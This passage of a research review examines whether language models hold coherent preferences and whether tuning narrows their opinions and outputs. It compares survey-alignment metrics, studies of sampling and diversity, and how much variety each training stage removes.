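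Smaller changes had large effects too. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to Oh and Demberg's relabeled moral dilemmas were similarly unstable. The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues report are compatible with this, because a list that ranges from kayaks to asteroid strikes will keep roughly the same order even if many close or contested choices flip.

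*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers ranked the values from the abstract comparisons and again from the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas, then measured the correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones). For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both settings, and about 0.7 when it could be neutral in the abstract comparisons but not in the dilemmas. A model's firm preferences therefore seem to predict its choices much better than preferences it states only because it has to pick a side. When models could be neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation was close to zero or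 below for many of them, partly because so few decisive answers were left to rank.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which tracks 2026 models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, still has them choose between two people, companies or countries. If a model's choice changes when the order of the options is swapped, the dashboard counts it as a tie. But it drops refusals, so the rankings leave out some of the models' reluctance to choose.

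### Making one option better

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices well and still fail on new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by improving one of the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. They took statements from the Mazeika study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5.

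They compared every step with 30 other statements and recorded how often the model chose the step. The rate against any one statement should never fall as the step improves. A model fails if, against the same statement, it chooses the fourth step 50% of the time and the better fifth step 48% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Better step chosen in direct comparison | Rates never fall | Rates show a clear trend |
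|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

On average across 16 model configurations, the rates never fell in 59.5% of cases. Models almost always picked the better of two steps when they saw both, but their choices between those steps and other statements were often inconsistent with that order. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 more consistent at every size. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found with their measures.

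The test is quite strict, because a series has six chances to fall. A model that gets each step right 92% of the time, independently, passes only about 60% of the time. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always chooses the ladder statement, however good or bad the step, passes too. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the ladders, had the highest pass rate, but its average rates were nearly flat.

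Ajayi and colleagues found the most failures on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data. One would expect this from a blend of incompatible opinions. However, the evidence for this explanation is very weak, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

Models also give inconsistent estimates of what a user would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If both flights cost the same, the model should also estimate that the second could rise by $80 before the user stops preferring it. The researchers found large inconsistencies,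 especially between these two kinds of estimate, even though they averaged repeated answers, which should largely cancel random variation. If AI judges that supply preference data behave similarly, which the study didn't test, their scores will depend on how the developer asks for them.

### Whether the preferences affect behavior

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in forced choices replicated.

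They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges compared texts written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, because texts written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached.

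So a model that consistently ranks one outcome above another doesn't write better when better writing would bring that outcome about. This makes the disturbing exchange rates less alarming as evidence of hidden goals. The preferences could still matter when a user asks for advice, and Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations.

### Whether training on scores creates consistency

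Single scores can't express a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so training on them may make a model more consistent than the population whose judgments it learned from. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor their critics tested this inference.

The inference also has a gap, because a reward model's scores can conflict across prompts, as in the discursive dilemma, and researchers who test a model for cycles put each comparison in a separate prompt. The scores would make the tuned model consistent across prompts only if the model learned something general from them about how good each outcome is. It might learn the same thing from predicting text, without any reward model, since many of the people who wrote the text have fairly consistent preferences.

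Comparing base models with their tuned versions would help, but Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models for most of their experiments. Ajayi and colleagues included one such pair, two versions of the Chinese model GLM-4.5. The rates never fell in 10.1% of cases for the base version and in 79.5% for the tuned version without reasoning. This gap may overstate the difference, because the researchers calculated the base model's preferences from its probabilities instead of counting its answers. Even a drop from 41.2% to 41.1% then counts as a fall, while a tuned model that gives the same answer every time shows no drop. A curve that only rises or only falls fitted both versions about equally well, so the base model's preferences may have been nearly as orderly as the tuned model's.

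## Whether tuned models express a narrower range of opinion than people

A tuned model can rank outcomes consistently and still give answers that few people would give. Researchers compare its answers with the public's by asking it questions from opinion surveys. Polling organizations have already asked thousands of people these questions and recorded their age, religion, income and politics.

Most of these studies find that tuned models vary their answers less than people do. But the measurements are fragile, and some well-known results may depend on which answer was listed first.

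### Putting a survey to a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that most later studies use. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question with options labeled A, B, C and so on. The researchers record the probability the model gives each letter, leave out the option to refuse, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They then compare this distribution with the share of people who chose each option.

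Survey answers often have an order. If everyone says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that says "not at all". The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all of the probability by one option costs 1. For ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between running totals:

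W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

Here F_P(i) is the share that distribution P gives to the first i options.

Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". Their running totals are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%. A model that always answers "a great deal" has a running total of 100% at every option, so the gaps between the two sets of totals are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which add up to a distance of 1.0. Santurkar and colleagues divide this distance by the largest possible one (3 for four options) and subtract the result from one, which gives an alignment score of 0.67.

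| Model's answers | Distance from people | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "a great deal" | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that answers at random gets the best score in the table, and the one that always gives the public's most popular answer scores worse than the one that always gives the second most popular. A model can therefore score fairly high without any information about what people think.

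### Nine models in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared the models' answers with those of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to the public's than any model's were. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

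The most extreme model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, and its approval of President Joe Biden was over 99%. The table compares its alignment scores with those of davinci, an OpenAI base model.

| Political group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
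| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was closest to liberals, which is what many people remember about the study, but it matched them less well than the base model did. To investigate this, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers until nearly all of the probability was on the group's most common one. The output of text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. It gave the typical liberal answer and left out the views of liberals who disagreed with that answer, which is consistent with a weak RLHF penalty.

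Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's opinions. The improvement tended to be similar for all groups, so the groups that the model had matched badly were still matched worse than the others.

The study also found that no model stayed closest to the same groups on every topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues describe such views as "a patchwork of disparate opinions", which sounds like the incoherent blend that skeptics of averaging expect. They also point out that individuals hold mixed views; a person can be liberal about taxes and conservative about religion without contradicting herself.

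### The effect of option order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argued that answers obtained in this way may have little to do with opinion. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. People split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

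All the models favored whichever answer had the letter A. To remove this bias, the researchers shuffled the options and averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' answers were then split almost perfectly evenly among the options on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they too were generally closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

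A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem to represent whichever groups do the same. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on low incomes, and that all the models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, within each demographic category, the well-matched groups gave the most even answers, and the widowed and the over-65s gave the least even ones. So the pattern doesn't show that the training text contained more writing by the well-matched groups.

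The two papers seem to contradict each other, since one describes a tuned model as far too concentrated and the other describes tuned models as too even. Much of the conflict may come from averaging answers over different orders of the options. For example, a model that always answers "A" gives all of its probability to one option in any single prompt, but its answers are perfectly even when averaged over every order. Evenness after shuffling therefore doesn't mean that a user would see a variety of answers. Near certainty in one prompt may also reflect a preference for a letter rather than an opinion.

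However, a liking for the letter A wouldn't easily explain why text-davinci-003 gave typical liberal answers, and Santurkar and colleagues say their results held when they reordered the options. The census questions are also a rather strange test, because it is unclear what a model should answer when asked about its sex or its health insurance. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link between evenness and alignment scores in opinion surveys.

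### Base and chat models before and after survey training

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They asked each version to answer as a member of one of 22 American groups and measured the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the group's real answers. They then fine-tuned both versions on the results of 3,229 other Pew questions and measured again. They used the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, as a second test.

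| Source of answers | Distance, Pew questions | Distance, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| People resampled from the same group | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The base model matches these groups' opinions barely better than an even split across the answers would, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would predict. The chat model does much worse than an even split. Suh and colleagues trace this to high probabilities on a single letter, such as A. Some of the chat model's extra distance may therefore come from a tendency to pick certain letters.

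Larger base models contained some information about opinion. With the best of three prompts, Llama 3 70B had a distance of 0.138 on the Pew questions before any training on survey data. The objection that base models merely spread their answers evenly across the options is strongest for small models.

Survey training nearly removed the difference between the base and chat-tuned versions on the Pew questions, so chat tuning had not permanently damaged the model's ability to represent a spread of opinion. But neither version became accurate. Survey training closed a little under half of the gap between the base model and the resampled people.

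The researchers also trained a copy of the base model on only the most common answer in each group (the mode) instead of the full split (the mixture). Its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, compared with 0.106 for the model trained on the full split. That was hardly better than a model that had seen no survey results, so most of the benefit of survey training came from seeing how people divided.

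### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer might still contain information about the other answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on GPT-4o. They told it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. Over 200 separate requests it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. But when they asked for a list of 20 such choices in a single reply, the proportions came out nearly right. (The lists had almost the same order from one request to the next, so the model was composing a suitable list and not drawing at random.)

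Raising the temperature would not have restored the 70-to-30 split. In that task, the log-odds of A over B at temperature zero were 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Temperature divides the log-odds, so bringing the odds back to seven to three would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

To study opinions, Jang and colleagues then wrote 100 short profiles of Americans, listing each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. They had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as each person. They compared the pooled answers with Pew's results using total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46, but it fell to 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o once per question to estimate the percentages.

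They also asked some of the questions 50 times each. For 57 of 100 combinations of a profile and a question, the answer was the same every time. Many Americans fit a profile with six traits, and they disagree with one another, so a single repeated answer doesn't reflect their range of opinion. It would be no fault if each profile stood for one real person, who would presumably say the same thing a minute later. The pooled distance is better evidence of a problem, because it stayed about the same (0.48) when the researchers copied the profiles from people who had actually answered each question.

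In GPT-4o, a good deal of information about minority opinions survives training, but it rarely affects the answer the model gives when asked to take a position. Someone who asks how Americans divide on gun control will get only a rough estimate of each side's size, since a distance of 0.22 puts more than one respondent in five in the wrong place. Pew also publishes its results, so GPT-4o may partly be repeating reports of the same polls.

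Tuned models have more trouble than base models sampling from a requested distribution. Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three small models on artificial tasks such as choosing between A and B. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.19 or 0.20 for the base versions and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. The base versions had seen worked examples first, which might have given them an advantage, but for Qwen2.5 most of the difference remained when both versions received the same prompt.

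When the researchers varied the order of the answer options and the wording of the questions from one request to the next, GPT-4o's distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Random noise could produce some improvement, because almost any variety helps a model that had none. But the differences between Democratic and Republican profiles also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68.

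### How often two answers match

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety directly. Their collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The sum is over all possible answers a. For the 40-30-20-10 split above, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by people's. A ratio of 1 means two of the model's answers match as often as two people's answers do, and a ratio of 2 means the model's effective number of choices is half that of people. A model that always gave the same answer to this question would have a ratio of 3.3.

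The researchers asked four small tuned models to answer three surveys as members of various demographic groups. The table gives each model's median ratio before any training on survey answers.

| Model | General Social Survey | American National Election Studies | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
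| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Three of the four models repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people. The fourth was close to the human level from the start, so tuning doesn't always narrow a model's range of opinion. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on more than about 3,000 human answers, every model's median ratio to the human rate was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

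Smaller amounts of training sometimes narrowed a model's range of answers. Qwen3.5 2B, the model that needed no correction, reached a ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it recovered. Random error can have this effect even when it favors no particular answer. Suppose people split 50 to 50, and a small training sample leaves the model at 70 to 30, equally likely in either direction. The model is right on average across such samples, but two of its answers match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while two people's answers match only 50% of the time.

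Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from people's:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The right side contains the forward KL divergence, which imitation training reduces. If this divergence falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The answers of a model that imitates people closely enough must therefore vary about as much as people's answers do. RLHF has no such guarantee because it optimizes for a different target. The researchers accept that a gap due to the target could remain no matter how much preference data a developer collects.

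A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If it reversed the example and gave "not at all" 40% of the time and "a great deal" 10%, its ratio would be exactly 1. In this study the answers also improved. Across models and surveys, the median total variation distance fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning to between 0.06 and 0.11 after it.

### Spread, center and groups

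People who complain that language models lack diversity often conflate three faults: answers that vary too little, answers centered in the wrong place, and portrayals of groups as more uniform than they are. A model can have one of these faults without the others. If people's answers are spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 2 has the right center but no spread, while a model that answers 3, 4 and 5 equally often has the right spread but is centered two points too high.

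Errors about groups can cancel out in a national total. In the table, city and rural residents are equal in number, and each figure is the share who answer yes.

| | City residents | Rural residents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Model that exaggerates group differences | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model that ignores group differences | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both models match the national figure, but the first turns each group into a stereotype, which researchers call identity flattening, and the second treats the groups as interchangeable.

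There is wide evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a benchmark by Xie and colleagues that compares data generated by 15 models with seven social science datasets. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the benchmark shows the same loss of variety. But this loss need not distort the differences between groups. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models strongly understated how much people's well-being varies, yet largely preserved the pattern of which income groups vary more and which less.

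Evidence is mixed on whether models vary their answers by group. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites work by Boelaert and colleagues in which models gave nearly the same answers whichever group they were told to imitate. Wang's own results look more like stereotyping. He had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, the countries' simulated averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve the results, and the models could hardly predict how individuals' answers differed within a country. Averaging the results of neighboring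 countries gave more accurate national figures than any of the models did.

The same study shows that an unclear prompt can make the center of a model's answers appear to be in the wrong place. On some questions the models ranked the countries backwards. The prompt had numbered the scale without saying what either end meant, and the reversal went away when Wang described the two ends in words. Someone who saw only the first answers might have concluded that the models had strange beliefs about Europeans.

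Fine-tuning can restore variety to a model's answers without reproducing other patterns in human answers. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 took the place of 929 people in an experiment about attacking guarded targets, in which each person estimated where the defender had installed new security measures. People gave 340 different combinations of estimates, and GPT-4.1 gave 19. Fine-tuning on small samples of the human answers raised that number to between 244 and 374. But none of the fine-tuned models reliably reproduced the original experiment's statistical results, such as how people's responses depended on what the defender had disclosed.

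*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports something similar for 37 models that answered a workplace survey as Lithuanian employees. The models usually got the direction of relationships between answers right. But a simple classifier could tell their answers from real ones almost perfectly, and the best model's answers were no closer to people's than those from a standard statistical method that used no language model.

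### Whose views go missing

When a model's range of opinion is too narrow, its answers leave out people in every group who disagree with the typical answer. Text-davinci-003's answers showed over 99% approval of Biden, which left out the Democrats who disapproved of him as well as the Republicans. Adding more liberal or conservative raters wouldn't restore the dissenting views within either group if training then concentrates on each group's most common answer.

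Identifying particular groups is harder. Santurkar and colleagues list people over 65, the widowed, Mormons and frequent churchgoers as poorly represented by every model they tested. They note that almost none of the workers described in the InstructGPT paper were over 65, which could explain why the models represent that age group poorly. How evenly a group's answers are spread could instead explain the poor representation, at least for older and widowed people.

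The survey-trained models provide a little evidence about older people, because their answers are no longer close to an even split. After survey training that included no groups defined by age, Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.115 for people over 65 and between 0.093 and 0.101 for the younger age groups. It therefore still represented older Americans somewhat less accurately. The difference is small, however, and may not be caused by who rated the model's responses.

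For small groups, much of the apparent error comes from sampling noise in the surveys. After training, the same model's distance was 0.159 for Muslims and 0.094 for moderates. But so few Muslims took part in the survey that resampling their responses alone produced a distance of 0.089, compared with 0.016 for moderates. Subtracting these distances leaves about the same error for both groups, 0.070 for Muslims and 0.078 for moderates.

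Other evidence suggests that models fit majority and Western populations best. Wang, Hunt and colleagues found the closest match for White participants, even after balancing the training sample by ethnicity. Wang's review of earlier work includes a comparison of five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories, in which the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the tests by Skobelev and colleagues, the three models that repeated themselves too often did so most on the World Values Survey, the only multi-country survey in the set.

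The political tilt of tuned models is more disputed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the shift towards liberals in the 2023 data could come from biases in how models pick options. That would not explain every report of a left-leaning model, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the early alignment scores as measures of any model's politics.

### What is known about recent commercial models

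Much of this evidence comes from small open models or older commercial ones, partly because companies don't usually release the base versions of their best models for comparison. But Jang and colleagues repeated their artificial sampling tasks on several newer commercial systems. The table gives the number each model chose most often when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, its average total variation distance when it made one choice per request, and its largest distance on any task when it listed 20 choices at once.

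| Model | Favorite number | Average distance, one choice | Largest distance, list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78% of answers) | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.35 | 0.00 |

All four showed the gap between describing and sampling. GPT-5.4 sampled noticeably better than GPT-4o, so newer models may be improving, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number in all 200 requests. These tasks don't involve opinions, and a model could be bad at imitating coin flips but still give varied answers about immigration. The companies have since released stronger models.

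Results from multiple-choice surveys may not apply to ordinary conversations with these systems. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models refused to answer as little as 1–2% of the time, even though developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite research in which the option letter a model favored didn't consistently match its free-form answers. If a model gave everyone who asked about abortion the same fair account of both sides, a survey that accepts only one letter would record no variety.

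## Which stage of training narrows the output

Most tuned models give less varied survey answers than people do, but surveys of finished models can't show which training step removed the variety. Knowing the step would help developers choose a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective favors concentrated output when β is low, so if the variety is lost there, a better objective could prevent much of the loss. But if a model already gives only a few answers before preference training starts, changing that objective may do little to preserve variety.

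A bound proved by Skobelev and colleagues implies that close imitation shouldn't narrow a model. They also fine-tuned four models on human-written solutions to coding problems. Some of the models started out more repetitive than the human solutions and others more varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. If SFT does narrow a model, the cause is more likely to be a lack of variety in the example answers, or habits the base model already had.

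### Similar answers within and between models

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had more than 70 models each answer 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, 50 times per request. They then used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and compared the lists by cosine similarity.

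In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output.

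Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length, even when their ideas differ. The researchers therefore reused the answers of 43 of the original models and measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm had sorted the answers by idea.

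In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the shared topic doesn't explain all of the repetition. The true excess could be larger, because the different-idea pairs also came from models and may share a writing style.

Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use it.

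They also checked the original study's main example, its claim that metaphors for time form two clusters, about rivers and weavers. Of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver (some answers contained several comparisons). In the original data, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were at least as repetitive as it implied. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

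People have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 80% of people asked for a metaphor for time would choose a river, the models are reproducing the mix of human answers, but if only 30% would, the models are much closer to always giving the most common one. We can't tell which is happening without human answers to compare.

### Favorites in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models acquire their most common answers before any tuning. They used the same 100 requests to compare successive training stages of two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at two sizes each. After SFT alone, the average similarity among a model's answers already exceeded 0.7 for most requests. DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised it only modestly. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after SFT also tended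 to do so after the later stages.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas, so the level itself isn't very informative. The comparison between stages is better evidence because every stage was given the same requests. But a modest rise in similarity can mean a substantial loss of variety. If the average rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the distance between answers falls by a fifth. The comparison also can't show how much variety SFT removed. It starts after SFT because a base model needs special prompts to answer requests at all.

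To find out whether SFT creates a model's favorites or only reveals them, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It had a clear favorite image for every topic except hope, but none of these images had appeared in the training metaphors.

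They next repeated the fine-tuning with one extra metaphor for each topic. How far each added metaphor's image spread depended on how often the model had used that image before.

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of new metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favorite | 48–92% |
| The model's sixth most common | 1–12% |
| A food the model had never used | The image did not take hold |

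One of the food metaphors began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". After training on it, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its responses.

SFT can introduce a pattern as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify, but their own follow-up contradicts this. Their model learned an implausible metaphor for time that was repeated only five to seven times in about a thousand training examples, less than 1% of the set. Commercial datasets contain far more examples, and a habit shared by the people or models that wrote them could easily appear thousands of times.

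The last experiment used no fine-tuning. When the researchers gave base models the words "Here is a metaphor about time" to continue, their images varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the same prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", the variety largely disappeared. Llama 3.1 used a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 used a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time. On the other four topics, the most common image made up 16% to 56% of answers.

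A base model's output is a mixture of many kinds of writing, which may explain the change. Suppose ten kinds of writer are equally common, and each uses a different favorite image 80% of the time. No favorite then appears in more than about 8% of the mixture. But if a prompt sounds like one kind of writer, the model will use that writer's favorite 80% of the time. SFT trains a model to write like a helpful assistant whatever the request, so it could narrow the output in the same way, even if the model can still imitate the other kinds of writer.

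It's less clear where the assistant's favorites come from. Recent pretraining data contains text written by earlier chatbots, which probably includes phrases like "Sure! Happy to help". Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because it may have seen more such text, but they didn't test this. Some apparent effects of pretraining could therefore come from other companies' preference training, through the chatbot text in the pretraining data.

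### Measuring the loss at each stage

Researchers earlier mostly blamed preference training. In an influential 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, models wrote less varied summaries after RLHF than after SFT. But according to Skobelev and colleagues, the same study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites another study that found SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

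Newer comparisons include the base model and show losses of variety at more than one stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures variety by how well a separate base model can predict one response after seeing the others. If the responses repeat each other, the last one is easy to predict. The score is also weighted by how plausible each response is, so that gibberish doesn't count as variety. For OLMo 2 7B, the score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

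In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of OLMo 3 7B that share a base model. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
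|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other AI models, and it lost most of its variety at that point. The Instruct version began as a copy of Think after SFT and had a second round of SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. Its variety rose from 38% of the base model's to 62%. The same training method therefore removed variety in one case and restored some in the other, which suggests that the example answers matter more than the method. (Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining a model that has already collapsed might raise variety for other reasons.)

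DPO then removed over a third of the Instruct version's remaining diversity, but it removed little from Think, which had little left. Studying only Think would therefore suggest that SFT causes the narrowing, while measuring Instruct only before and after DPO would point to preference training. The Instruct results also suggest that the later stages can matter more than Fortier and colleagues' modest rises imply.

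RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO and kept nearly all of its variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model. But its rewards came from domains such as mathematics, code and instruction following. It seems to have learned little about writing stories, since an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, where the rewards come from people's preferences.

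Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the Think version's loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. In story writing, the base model's 16 responses were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories, while the tuned Think and Instruct versions produced about 2.6. Yet the AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. Most readers would probably accept less variety for a better story if they wanted only one, but it is less appealing if millions of people receive the same story.

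### Elias in the lighthouse

If models only repeated what was common in their pretraining text, the words that recur in their stories should be common there too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tested this on 20,000 stories that four recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, wrote when asked for a story with no details given. At least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

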